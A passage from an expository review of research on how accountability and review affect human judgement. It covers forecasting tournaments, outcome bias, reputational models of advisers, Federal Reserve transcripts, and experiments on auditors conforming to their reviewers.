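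### Rules that people can state and patterns that they remember

Even where process accountability helps, the benefit may depend on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) tested this in three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*. In the first, 131 students learned to predict how popular simple mobile phones would be with elderly customers. The phones were blue or red, tall or wide, and had four or five buttons. After each prediction, the students saw the phone's "actual" popularity. Some expected to be interviewed about how they had made their predictions and scored on their justification, while the others expected to be scored only on accuracy.

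In one version of the task, each feature had a fixed effect, so blue might add ten points to any phone's popularity. In the other, features mattered only in combination, so blue might help a tall phone and hurt a wide one. Across the three studies, process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability when the effects added up, but had no advantage when they depended on each other.

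De Langhe and his co-authors thought that people who expect to explain their method look for rules they can state one feature at a time, such as "blue is good". Such rules fail when the features interact, and people then do better by remembering whole phones and comparing new ones with them. Loan officers face such interactions. A missed payment may mean little for a young bakery with rising sales but a lot for an old one with falling sales.

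The explanation is less certain than the result, because Hoffmann and colleagues found no such change of strategy in the experiment described earlier. In two of the three phone studies, the effect also depended on how analytical the participants were, so a manager cannot assume the same review would help everyone on a team.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang and colleagues objected that earlier experiments had mostly lasted a single session and used tasks where the researchers knew the right answer and the best way to reach it. They studied 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, the volunteers could estimate the probabilities of up to 137 events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile before 1 June 2015, and could change their forecasts until the outcome was known.

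Everyone took a 90-minute online course in forecasting. It taught them, for example, to ask how often similar events had happened before and to review their past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable only for accuracy, only for process, or for both equally.

Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often, opening news links and citing sources. The other half was based on ratings by forecasters outside the experiment, who read anonymous explanations and judged how useful they were and how well they applied what the course taught. About 11 people rated each explanation.

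The accuracy score was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. If a forecaster gives a missile test a 75% chance and the test takes place, the score is

$$(1-0.75)^2 + (0-0.25)^2 = 0.125$$

The table gives the score of each group's average forecast. The last column shows how persuasive each group's explanations were, measured by how often the outside readers changed their own forecasts after seeing one.

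| What the researchers judged | Brier score (lower is better) | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process only | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Someone who always assigned a 63% probability to the correct answer on yes-or-no questions would score about 0.27, and someone who always assigned it 59% would score about 0.34. The difference between the first and last groups is therefore real but modest. It was smaller for individuals than for group averages, and on one of the two measures of individual accuracy it was not statistically significant.

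Individuals in the accuracy and process groups did about equally well on questions that appeared early in the season, but the accuracy group did better on later ones, a difference that a single-session experiment would not have shown. One would expect this if people who are held accountable for results experiment more and gradually learn what works.

Process accountability had its own advantage in sharing knowledge, because process-accountable forecasters wrote explanations that led more readers to change their forecasts. When readers changed their forecasts after reading an explanation, they became more accurate 85% of the time. The average improvement per change was about the same whichever group had written the explanation.

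The group judged on both accuracy and process was more accurate than the process group and more persuasive than the accuracy group. It was no more accurate than the accuracy group and no more persuasive than the process group, so the case for judging people on both depends on whether an organisation wants accurate forecasts as well as explanations that colleagues will use.

Forecasters who reported using the course's methods were more accurate in all three groups, yet the group with the most reason to use them was the least accurate. The methods may have helped less when people applied them for a score than when people applied them because they seemed useful. Opening many news links may also have been a sign of curiosity in earlier years, in which case rewarding people for it would not make them curious.

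Feedback is another possible explanation. Forecasters judged on accuracy received a score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month, while those judged on process received one a month. Both groups learned how events had turned out, but the accuracy scores showed forecasters more directly how well they were doing.

The tournament is weaker evidence on whether accountability helps at all. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, far worse than the 0.282 of a comparison group judged on accuracy. But the unaccountable group also had no training or feedback, and the researchers acknowledged that the groups were not properly matched. The lack of feedback might explain much of the gap, but the lack of training probably does not, because untrained forecasters judged on accuracy scored 0.269.

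The conditions also favoured learning from results, because every question had a clear answer within months. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults.

### Satisfying the reviewer without deciding better

People who answer for results can improve the measured result without improving their decisions. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying in advance for services, which cost the firm money. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that managers of intelligence analysts could take on more easy questions or reclassify errors as "almost right".

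Judging by results can also be unfair. If an analyst warns of a disaster and the government prevents it, the warning looks wrong. Tetlock and Mellers cite the Y2K computer problem as a case people still argue about. In 1999, experts warned that computers might fail at the turn of the century, companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong.

People who are judged on their process can focus on looking rigorous. Reviewers may encourage this by mistaking effort for quality. *The input bias*, an article on how visible effort distorts judgments of results, gives the example of an employee who spends long hours at the office to seem hard-working. Similarly, a loan officer could attach a dozen documents to a file after opening only two.

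An organisation can review both process and results without averaging two scores. Some financial firms limit how much risk a trader may take and reward profit made within those limits. Tetlock and Mellers point out that such a firm can fire a trader for making too much money if he broke the limits to do it.

### Reviewers who know how it turned out

A supervisor who promises to judge only a loan officer's reasoning may find the promise hard to keep if he already knows that the borrower defaulted. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result reveals nothing more about how good the decision was.

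Results are often fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, pointed out that a reviewer may not know what the decision-maker knew at the time. A loan officer whose borrower defaults within a month may have ignored a warning that her supervisor never saw. To show that results bias reviewers, an experiment has to give them everything relevant that the decision-maker knew and vary only the result.

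In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of pain from a heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

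Across all matched pairs of cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher. Students rated the successful decision higher in 44% of comparisons, the unsuccessful one higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, so the design probably understated the bias. In the later experiments, students who were asked said results should not count, but they still counted them.

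Twenty students is a very small sample, but other research has found the same tendency. In *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, people evaluated a dam manager who had decided to hold back excess water. The researchers separately varied the chance of heavy rain, which determined whether his decision was sensible, and whether the rain came. People's evaluations still depended on whether it came.

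A decision-maker who expects this bias has reason to protect herself. A surgeon may avoid a worthwhile operation because a death would look like bad judgement, and an auditor may keep quiet about a suspicion that could prove unfounded. A promise to review only the process will not reassure them unless they believe the reviewer can ignore the result. One remedy is to have the reviewer judge the file before anyone knows how the case turned out.

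People held accountable for their process still respond to results. In an experiment by Tetlock and a colleague, they reacted more strongly to near misses than people who answered only for results. They put less money into investments that had nearly failed and more into those that had nearly succeeded. This may be sensible when a near failure reveals a risk, but not when it was only bad luck.

### An adviser who wants to look able

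Economists have studied a different reason for bad advice. In their models, the adviser reasons correctly but cares about his reputation. Suppose a minister asks an adviser whether the economy will grow next year (state A) or shrink (state B). Everyone knows that A has a probability of 0.7. Half of all advisers are able, and their evidence always points to the true state. The other half have random evidence, which points to A or B equally often. No adviser knows which sort he is, and each wants the minister to think him able.

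Suppose first that the minister hears the advice but never connects it with the result, and assumes that advisers report their evidence honestly. Able advisers then say A 70% of the time, and guessers say it 50% of the time. The chance that someone who says A is able is

$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{says A})=\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.5}=\frac{0.35}{0.60}\approx0.58$$

For someone who says B, it is

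$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{says B})=\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.5}=\frac{0.15}{0.40}=0.375$$

An adviser whose evidence points to B therefore looks better if he says A, so he says A even though B is more likely to be true. The chance that his evidence points to B and B is true is 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.225. The chance that it points to B but A is true is 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175. Given evidence for B, the probability that B is true is thus 0.225/(0.225 + 0.175), or about 0.56.

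Once the minister realises that every adviser says A, the advice is worthless to her. It is right 70% of the time, which she could have achieved without an adviser, whereas honest advice would be right 75% of the time. She also learns nothing about which advisers are able. An adviser still has no reason to say B if he expects her to think less of anyone who does.

Now suppose she also sees what happens to the economy. If an adviser was right, the probability that he is able is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. An adviser who was wrong cannot be able, because able advisers never err. The adviser with evidence for B can therefore expect a reputation of 0.56 × 2/3, or 0.375, if he says B, but only 0.44 × 2/3, or about 0.29, if he says A.

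| What the minister sees | Reputation from honestly saying B | Reputation from falsely saying A |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.375 | 0.58 |
| Advice and result | 0.375 | 0.29 |

Seeing the result encourages honesty only if the minister sees it often enough. If she sees it with probability *r*, an adviser who falsely says A earns 0.29*r* + 0.58(1 − *r*) on average, while one who honestly says B earns 0.375 whether or not she sees the result. Honesty is at least as rewarding only when *r* is at least 5/7, or about 71%. If the minister usually leaves office before the forecast comes due, her advisers will still say A.

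### When seeing the result is not enough

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, analysed a general version of this problem. He found that it is safer for a reviewer to see decisions when she is also likely to see their consequences, but that seeing the decisions can do harm even when she always sees the consequences.

His example can be applied to a fund manager who must choose between shares and bonds. Shares are the right choice if a boom is coming, bonds are right if a slump is coming, and booms and slumps are equally likely. Half of all managers are able, which means that they always recognise a coming boom but guess when a slump is coming. The other half always guess.

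Suppose an investor sees both what the manager bought and what the market did, and assumes that managers follow their evidence. If the market booms, the manager's reputation rises to two-thirds if he bought shares and falls to 0 if he bought bonds, because an able manager would not have bought bonds before a boom. If the market slumps, his reputation stays at 0.5 even if he bought shares, because a manager who bought shares before a slump may or may not be able. Buying shares therefore never leaves him with a worse reputation than buying bonds, which also leaves it at 0.5 in a slump.

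A manager whose evidence points to a slump knows that a slump has a two-thirds probability, so buying bonds would be best for the investor. But buying bonds gives him an expected reputation of about 0.33, while buying shares gives him about 0.56. He therefore buys shares, as does every other manager, and they choose correctly only half the time.

Now suppose the investor sees only whether the choice paid off. A success raises the manager's reputation to 0.6 and a failure lowers it to 0.4, whichever asset he bought. When he has evidence of a slump, his expected reputation is 0.53 if he buys bonds and 0.47 if he buys shares, so he follows his evidence. Managers then choose correctly five times in eight, and the investor learns something about which managers are able.

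The harm comes from being better at reading one state than the other. The advisers on the economy read both states equally well, so all that mattered for them was whether they were right, and the minister lost nothing by seeing their advice together with the result. Prat showed that watching the decision backfires when one kind of evidence reflects much better on a person's ability than the other, because someone with the less flattering evidence then wants to act as if he had the flattering kind.

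The investor would have trouble not looking at the manager's holdings, because once he has honestly bought bonds or shares, seeing them would help her judge him. But not looking helps her only if he believes beforehand that she will not look. Prat noted that the more than 30 countries with open-government codes all allow some secrecy while officials are still making a decision, which fits his argument that the public should not see a decision before its consequences.

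He also cited a 1992 finding that US pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did. Professional investors question pension fund managers about their strategies, while people who buy mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns. The finding is consistent with the model but is a weak test of it, because the two kinds of fund serve different clients.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

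The US Federal Reserve provides a closer test. Its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, had long taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes. Most members believed the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, during a congressional inquiry, members learned that typed transcripts of past meetings existed. The committee then agreed to publish transcripts after a five-year delay.

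The older transcripts therefore record what members said when they expected nobody outside to read their exact words, while the later ones record what they said knowing the public eventually would. The committee already published its votes, so the change mainly made the discussion public.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared the two periods in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They found that members were less likely after the change to voice disagreement with the interest rate that Chairman Alan Greenspan proposed. Prat's model predicts this conformity. But the economy also changed during the 1990s, and members may have had less to disagree about.

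Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat dealt with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018) by comparing newer members with experienced ones. Both groups faced the same economy, but newer members had more need to build a reputation, so they should have changed more if publication affected members through their reputations. The researchers used software that sorts speech into topics by which words tend to occur together.

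The researchers found both more preparation and more conformity. When the committee reviewed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures than before, relative to experienced members. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they participated less. The researchers also measured each member's influence by how much that member's topics appeared in colleagues' later remarks. Newer members' influence grew, which suggested to the researchers that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

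That conclusion assumes that influence is a sign of useful information. A member might bring more figures to impress future readers, and colleagues might discuss those figures without setting a better rate. The comparison also misses any change that affected new and experienced members equally. The transcripts do not record frank conversations that may have moved to the corridor or the telephone.

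After the five-year delay, readers would know roughly how the economy had developed, but not how it would have developed under the rate a dissenter preferred, because the committee sets only one rate. Even visible results might therefore reveal little about an individual member's judgement, which leaves more room for conformity than in the example of the minister.

### Where psychologists and economists disagree

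Both fields predict conformity when people know what a reviewer expects and the reviewer judges mainly their choices. Tetlock's participants moved towards the views of a known audience, and the minister's advisers move towards the more likely state. The advisers do so even if the minister has no preference between A and B, as long as she thinks able people say A more often. Keeping her opinions private would not reduce this conformity, although it does in Tetlock's experiments.

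The two fields also describe the same behaviour by reviewers differently. The minister is right to mark down advisers who turn out wrong, because she cannot see their evidence and error is a sign of inability. Baron and Hershey's students already knew the odds the doctors had faced, so they were wrong to mark down those whose patients died. In practice a supervisor knows part of what the officer knew, so his reaction to a default is partly fair inference and partly bias, and the officer has to prepare for both.

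Psychologists and economists disagree most about the effect of making people answer for results. The older psychological experiments suggested that it makes them defensive or too eager to find a better method. In the economic example, it keeps the adviser honest. The forecasting tournament supports the economists' view, at least where people make many decisions and soon learn how they turned out. The older experiments may still be a better guide to a single high-stakes choice, where someone feels pressure over the result but has no chance to learn from it. The economic models leave out both stress and learning on the job.

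Psychologists have also favoured letting reviewers see more of the process, while Prat showed that seeing more can do harm. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Prat's reviewer sees only what the agent did, never the evidence behind it. If an adviser could show the minister the falling factory orders that led him to say B, she could check them herself, and he would have less to fear from giving the unpopular answer. An adviser with only a practised feeling that a slump is coming has no such evidence to show. The Federal Reserve's transcripts exposed members' positions and arguments together, so they cannot show whether members would have conformed less if readers had seen only the arguments.

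## What audit research found about auditors whose work is reviewed

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether people can rely on them. Other people nearly always review the auditor's work, and she knows that they will. Researchers can therefore study how review affects professionals doing familiar tasks. Their experiments suggest that expecting a review makes auditors more cautious and often more thorough. Researchers also found that auditors leaned towards the reviewer's view, and that reviewers penalised auditors for being suspicious, even though reviewers are supposed to encourage suspicion.

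### Who reads an auditor's work

Suppose a furniture maker reports that its customers owe it $2 million. A staff auditor, the team's most junior member, picks some unpaid invoices, looks for later payments and asks the company about any that are overdue. She records what she did, found and concluded in a *working paper*. A senior auditor reads it, then a manager, then the partner who will sign the opinion, and any of them can send it back with questions. An outside inspector may also review the file later, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's inspectors do for audits of listed companies in the United States.

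Review can improve an audit because the senior auditor catches the junior's mistakes, or because the junior makes fewer mistakes when she expects a review. Only the second is an observer effect. Hegazy and Kamareldawla (2024), in *The Impact of Audit Review and Related Accountability on Auditor Performance*, wrote that researchers began to recognise in the 1990s that expecting a review can be enough to make auditors more vigilant. In earlier experiments they describe, auditors who expected a superior to review them tested more items, and a wider range of items. Auditors who expected to discuss their work with the reviewer examined the evidence more thoroughly and were better at spotting a warning sign of fraud. But in a 1995 experiment, auditors who expected a review wrote down more justifications but not different kinds, so the main effect may have been longer documentation.

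These experiments may understate the observation gap, a weakness that studies of students do not have. An auditor who has worked under review for years may keep her habits even when a researcher tells her that nobody will see her answers to one exercise.

### Stronger pressure and more cautious figures

An error in a company's accounts is *material* if it is large enough that it could reasonably be expected to change a decision by someone relying on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the limit at 5% of profit before tax, which is $500,000 for a company with a pre-tax profit of $10 million. A lower limit is more conservative because the auditor treats smaller errors as material.

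In *Accountability and auditors' materiality judgments*, DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor (2006) asked 160 auditors to make materiality judgements under four levels of pressure. Nobody could connect an auditor with her answers at the first level (*anonymity*), but a reviewer could at the second (*review*). At the third (*justification*), she also had to give reasons, and at the fourth (*feedback*), she expected the reviewer to tell her how well she had done.

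Auditors who expected to justify their answers or to get feedback made more conservative judgements than those who were anonymous or expected only a review. Their judgements also varied less between auditors, and those under stronger pressure put in more effort. Etemadi and Jabari, in *The Role of Accountability in Auditors Judgment Quality*, used a similar design with 84 auditors in Iran. When these auditors evaluated the results of audit work, those under stronger pressure were also more cautious and put in more effort.

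DeZoort and colleagues found that auditors who expected only a review responded much like anonymous auditors. They may have found it easy to forget a reviewer who would ask them no questions. The anonymous auditors may also have kept imagining a reviewer out of habit, in which case both groups faced similar pressure.

It is harder to say whether the more cautious and uniform judgements were also more accurate, because nobody can look up the smallest error that would change a lender's or investor's decision. Suppose four anonymous auditors set limits of $400,000, $500,000, $700,000 and $800,000 for the same company, while four who must justify themselves set $400,000, $420,000, $450,000 and $450,000. If lenders and investors would ignore any error below $600,000, the anonymous auditors are right on average, although they disagree widely, and the others are all too strict. If an error of $430,000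 would make a lender refuse a loan, the auditors who had to justify themselves are much closer.

If the limit is too low, the team spends days on trivial matters at the client's expense, and if it is too high, the team may accept an error that misleads investors. Only the second mistake is likely to become a scandal, so an auditor who fears blame has a reason to set the limit below her own best estimate, just as the loan officer refused sound loans when her supervisor reviewed only defaults.

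Uniformity has some value, because similar companies should get similar treatment from any auditor. But auditors can also agree because they all fall back on the rule that is easiest to defend. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, which analyses figures from real audits, found that auditors' limits are related to revenue and assets as well as profit, and do not appear to be simply 5% of profit. The importance of each measure depends on circumstances such as how well the client is doing. If having to give reasons made auditors return to a flat 5%, their answers would vary less but would also reflect less of their knowledge.

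In their own experiment, Hegazy and Kamareldawla asked senior auditors at a firm in Egypt to assess the risk of fraud and the risk that the client's controls would fail, and to choose the type of audit report. They then compared the answers with a benchmark. One group expected a review and the other did not. The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any of these judgements, although the reviewed group came closer to the benchmark on control risk and was more cautious about fraud. Hegazy and Kamareldawla blame weak regulation, which they say puts too little pressure on Egyptian auditors for a review to matter. They may be right, but they did not repeat the experiment in a strictly regulated country, and the result could also have occurred if auditors always expect a review.

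### Mistakes that effort can mend

Pressure makes people try harder, but extra effort corrects only some mistakes. Kennedy used this idea to predict when accountability would help in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, a dissertation that won an award in 1993.

People make some errors because they stop early, judging that more work isn't worth what they would gain from it, such as accuracy or a decision they can justify. Accountability raises the value of a careful answer, so it should reduce these errors. Other errors, which Kennedy called data-related, arise from the information people have or the way their memory uses it, and accountability changes neither.

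Kennedy tested one error of each kind. For the effort-related kind, she used recency, which is giving too much weight to whatever one read last, in judgements about whether a company could stay in business. Business students showed this bias only when they did not have to justify their judgements. Professional auditors did not show it in either case. Kennedy suspected that they had brought careful habits from a job in which someone always asks for reasons.

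She tested the data-related kind with the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of setting aside what one already knows. For example, auditors who know that a company went bankrupt in June will probably overestimate how likely this would have seemed on the evidence available in January, because they cannot read the January accounts as if they did not know the outcome. Accountability did not reduce this error among students or auditors. In later experiments, having people explain why a particular outcome might not occur removed it.

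The results fit Kennedy's prediction, though testing one error of each kind is not enough to show that all errors divide this way. A later study weakens her guess about auditors' habits. In *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, Ashton and Kennedy (2002) found recency in staff auditors judging whether a company could stay in business, perhaps because junior staff have not been reviewed for long enough to pick up the habit. Having the auditors review their own judgements with a simple technique removed the bias, so the correction does not seem to require a superior.

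Whether effort improves a judgement can also depend on the auditor's knowledge. *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* reports an experiment in which auditors judged how likely a company was to have committed fraud. The researchers varied whether the client was likeable, which has no bearing on fraud, and whether auditors learned before or after reading the case that they would have to explain their judgement. Auditors thought fraud less likely when they liked the client. Learning beforehand that they would have to explain their judgement removed this bias only among auditors who had judged fraud risk before. Inexperienced auditors let the client's likeability affect how they interpreted statements about the managers' character and attitudes, even when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain their judgement. Auditors reported their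 own experience, and the researchers could not assign it at random, so experienced auditors may have differed in other ways.

In other experiments, accountability sometimes helped even people with little relevant knowledge. *Evaluation Apprehension* (Bagley, 2007) describes a 1997 study by Cloyd in which accountable people worked harder at a difficult tax question and did better regardless of their prior knowledge. Tan and Kao found in 1999 that accountability made no difference on a simple audit task. On a difficult one, it helped auditors who were strong in both knowledge and problem-solving, but also those who were weak in both. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can sometimes find it by spending longer with the file, if the file contains it.

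### Finding out what the reviewer thinks

Staff auditors work beside their managers for weeks and soon learn what those managers think. Tetlock's model predicts that people conform when they know their audience's views. This is a particular worry in auditing, because a manager who trusts the client needs a junior who will notice if that trust is misplaced.

Turner (2001), in *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy*, studied what evidence auditors look at when assessing whether a company could collect the money its customers owed it. Some auditors had a reviewer who was concerned about auditors spending time hunting for evidence against the client's explanations. Others had a reviewer who was concerned about auditors accepting those explanations too readily, and a third group's reviewer expressed no particular concern.

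Auditors with the trusting reviewer examined fewer items and based more of their search directly on what the client had told them. If the furniture maker says that a late-paying customer is waiting for a bank transfer, such an auditor might ask to see the transfer request but not check the customer's history of broken promises. The partner who reads her working paper will then see evidence that supports the client, but not that history.

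Auditors who did not know the reviewer's preference generally behaved as if the reviewer were sceptical. Tetlock's model would explain this as self-criticism prompted by not knowing the audience's views. But auditors know that their profession values scepticism, so they may have guessed what the reviewer wanted and conformed to that guess.

Turner also found that auditors who had to decide on an action examined fewer items, and spent less time on each, than those who only had to state a judgement. A real audit ends in action, so experiments that ask only for a judgement may make auditors look more thorough than they are at work.

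Knowing the reviewer's opinion can also change how auditors interpret evidence. People leaning towards one option tend to interpret new information as favouring it, which psychologists call *predecisional distortion*. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, tested whether a partner's view could trigger this. At the time, firms were moving towards reviewing work during the audit, so juniors heard their superiors' opinions earlier.

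In Wilks's experiment, auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. All learned the same partner's view, some before evaluating the evidence and some afterwards. Those who learned it beforehand rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with it, and their final judgements were closer to it. This difference suggests that the partner's view changed how they read the evidence, not only what they reported.

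This complicates the advice to announce a review early. Tetlock's mock jurors benefited from knowing in advance that they would have to justify a verdict, but nobody had told them which verdict their audience preferred. A partner could get this benefit without biasing the junior by telling her at the start that he will question her and withholding his opinion of the client until she has read the file.

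In a second experiment, Wilks asked auditors to predict how subordinates would respond to a superior's view. The auditors expected subordinates to agree with the view, but did not expect them to agree more if they heard it earlier. Partners may therefore see no need to wait before sharing their views.

Accountability alone does not seem to stop auditors from distorting evidence towards the option they are starting to prefer. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* found this distortion in both professions, though less among auditors. Holding people accountable reduced it somewhat among the salespeople but not among the auditors.

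In *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion*, Kim studied auditors from one large firm's offices in Australia and South Korea and found that they distorted evidence towards a superior's view but not towards the views of others. The distortion was strongest when the superior was clearly an expert and did not appear when there were signs that he lacked expertise. Kim suggests that this distortion may even make audits more efficient.

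If the partner's remark shaped how the junior read the evidence, he counts his own opinion twice when he takes the agreement in her paper as independent confirmation. This is a problem even though it is sensible to give weight to an expert's opinion.

### Does a more structured task prevent it?

An auditor has less room to slant a judgment when the task has clear rules. Duh, Chang and Chen (2007) tested this in *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* with 136 auditors, most of them fairly junior, from a large firm in Taiwan.

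Some of the auditors did an analytical review, which means checking a company's figures for unexpected changes. A chip maker's profit margin had risen sharply, and its manager attributed the rise to a different mix of sales and better production technology, though many other explanations were possible. The other auditors did a more structured task, testing the company's purchasing controls. The price on two of 32 purchase orders differed from the price on the invoice, and the company said the supplier had raised its prices after the orders went out.

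The auditors first rated how likely the client's explanation was to be right, from 0 to 100. They then read about the manager who would review their work and whose evaluation would affect their pay and promotion. One version of the manager stressed efficiency and had an 80% chance of accepting the client's explanation. Another asked for objectivity. A third was sceptical, read every detail and had a 10% chance of accepting it. The auditors then rated the likelihood again.

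| Reviewing manager | Profit margin: before | Profit margin: after | Purchasing controls: before | Purchasing controls: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the client | 62.5 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| Wants objectivity | 67.3 | 64.6 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Sceptical | 73.1 | 64.6 | 68.0 | 59.3 |

On the profit margin, auditors with a trusting manager raised their rating by 7.5 points, while those with a sceptical manager lowered theirs by 8.5. The changes differed significantly across the three groups. On the purchasing controls, all three groups lowered their ratings by similar amounts. Duh and colleagues concluded that auditors conform to the reviewer only when the task is loosely structured.

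The table gives some reason for doubt. In the profit-margin task, the group assigned the trusting manager happened to start lowest and the group assigned the sceptical one highest, before either had read about the manager. Unusually high and low answers tend to move towards the average when people answer again, so part of the change might have happened anyway. The final ratings did not differ significantly. Duh and colleagues did find a significant difference between the trusting and sceptical conditions after adjusting for each auditor's starting rating, but those groups had only 12 and 13 members.

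The contrast between the tasks is weaker still. After reading about their managers, auditors with a trusting manager ended 5.4 points above those with a sceptical one on the profit margin, and 6.0 points above them on the purchasing controls. The structure of the task made no difference to where the auditors finished. It is still plausible that clear rules limit conformity, but this experiment provides little evidence for it.

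The researchers also had trouble getting auditors to notice the manager's views. Two trial versions of the materials failed because readers did not clearly tell the three managers apart, so the final version stated the 80% and 10% chances. Real managers seldom give such numbers, though a junior auditor who has watched a manager for months may know his views without them.

### When a sceptical auditor finds nothing

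Scepticism takes time. Suppose the staff auditor notices that the furniture maker's sales rose while its delivery costs fell, and she goes over budget by spending two extra days investigating. Her manager will be delighted if she discovers that the company invented some of its sales. But if it just found a cheaper haulier, he will have to explain the two days to the partner when they uncovered no problem, even though her decision to investigate was equally good in both cases.

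In 2016, Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart studied how superiors evaluate auditors' scepticism. When staff showed an appropriate level of scepticism, evaluators rewarded those who found a misstatement and penalised those who found none. Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer repeated the study in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2019) and got the same result. They also tested a way of reducing the penalty, but it failed.

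The superiors who decide on an auditor's promotion show the same outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in people judging doctors. IFAC's *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I Incentives and Time* reports that superiors gave lower marks even when the auditor had kept them informed throughout, and even when they had approved the extra checks themselves. The lower marks therefore didn't come only from superiors who were unaware of the investigation and might reasonably have suspected that the auditor had wasted her time.

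Most oddities in a company's accounts presumably have an innocent explanation, so an auditor who follows up every one will be penalized far more often than rewarded. The auditor may then learn to accept the client's first answer.

This seems at odds with the finding that pressure makes auditors more conservative. One difference is how much time and money caution takes. An auditor in an experiment can write down a lower materiality limit in seconds and bears none of the expense of the additional testing. Following up an odd delivery cost takes days that she will have to explain to her manager. Review may therefore encourage auditors to be cautious in ways that look good to a reviewer, while discouraging extra work that uses up the budget.

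Rewarding auditors for justified suspicion, even when it turns up nothing, can make them less sceptical. *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (Shipman, 2021) reports three experiments by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer in which auditors who had received such a reward were less sceptical in later tasks, even though those tasks contained warning signs. The researchers' explanation is that auditors expect trouble over the wasted time, so when they are praised instead, they feel lucky and become unwilling to risk another search. If that is right, the reward fails because it comes as a surprise, and it might work better in a firm where auditors had come to expect it, though the experiments do not settle this.

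### Answering to several people at once

A staff auditor answers to her senior, but the client, the firm's partners, investors and regulators also judge the audit, and they want different things. Duh and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed about a company facing a lawsuit. Auditors who answered to the client, and knew what it wanted, chose a clean opinion. Auditors who answered to a partner known to prefer a qualified opinion chose a qualified opinion, which states a reservation.

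When clients and partners want different things, the client may have more influence on the auditor. Bagley summarises two experiments, by Gramling in 1999 and by Bierstaker and Wright in 2001. When the client pressed for lower fees, audit managers relied more on work done by the client's own staff, and auditors changed their plans and time budgets. The partner's preferences had no significant effect in either experiment.

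Answering to several reviewers also makes auditors more anxious. Bagley gave 136 auditors a simple task and a difficult one, and had them answer to nobody, to one reviewer or to several. Those who answered to several felt significantly more distress and more fear of evaluation. A single reviewer made no significant difference, possibly because auditors are used to having one. Bagley expected anxiety to harm performance on the difficult task but found no sign that it did.

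Hegazy and Kamareldawla review mixed evidence on outside inspectors. One 2009 study did not find that auditors made more conservative judgements when they were thinking about a later review of the audit. A 2013 study found that reviews within the firm were more timely and more helpful for improving auditors' work than outside inspections. Peecher and colleagues argued in 2013 that the way auditors are held accountable encourages them to work at or slightly above the level that avoids a penalty. If so, auditors whose files are checked against a checklist would make sure the checklist is complete.

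How accountable auditors feel does not always predict what they do. Many audit reports now include *key audit matters*, a section describing the issues that mattered most in the audit. In *The effect of key audit matters and management disclosures on auditors' judgements*, Ma, Coram and Troshani (2023) gave 50 experienced Australian auditors a case with an uncertain valuation. The auditors felt less accountable when they could describe the problem in their report, or when the company's own notes explained it in detail. Yet when both applied, they demanded a larger correction to the accounts. Ma and colleagues suggest that disclosing the problem twice made it more prominent. The study had only 50 people across four conditions and needs repeating, but it suggests that researchers should not measure the effect of review by asking people how accountable they feel.

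### Who pays the auditor

All these experiments assume that the company under audit hires the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who upsets the company may lose next year's work, whatever her superiors think of her files. Researchers cannot easily test how much this matters in financial auditing, because nobody has the true figures to compare with the audited ones. It is easier to test in pollution auditing, because someone else can measure the same chimney again.

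In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid private auditors to measure and report their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment there. For one group of plants, the researchers changed how auditors were assigned and paid, and whether anyone re-checked their readings. The other plants kept the existing system.

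Under that system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. The regulator received a complete set of reports but learned almost nothing from them about actual pollution. An auditor who wants to satisfy both the plant and the regulator would be expected to report a figure just under the limit. If the limit is 150 and true emissions are 190, a report of 148 keeps the plant out of trouble and is more believable than a report of 60.

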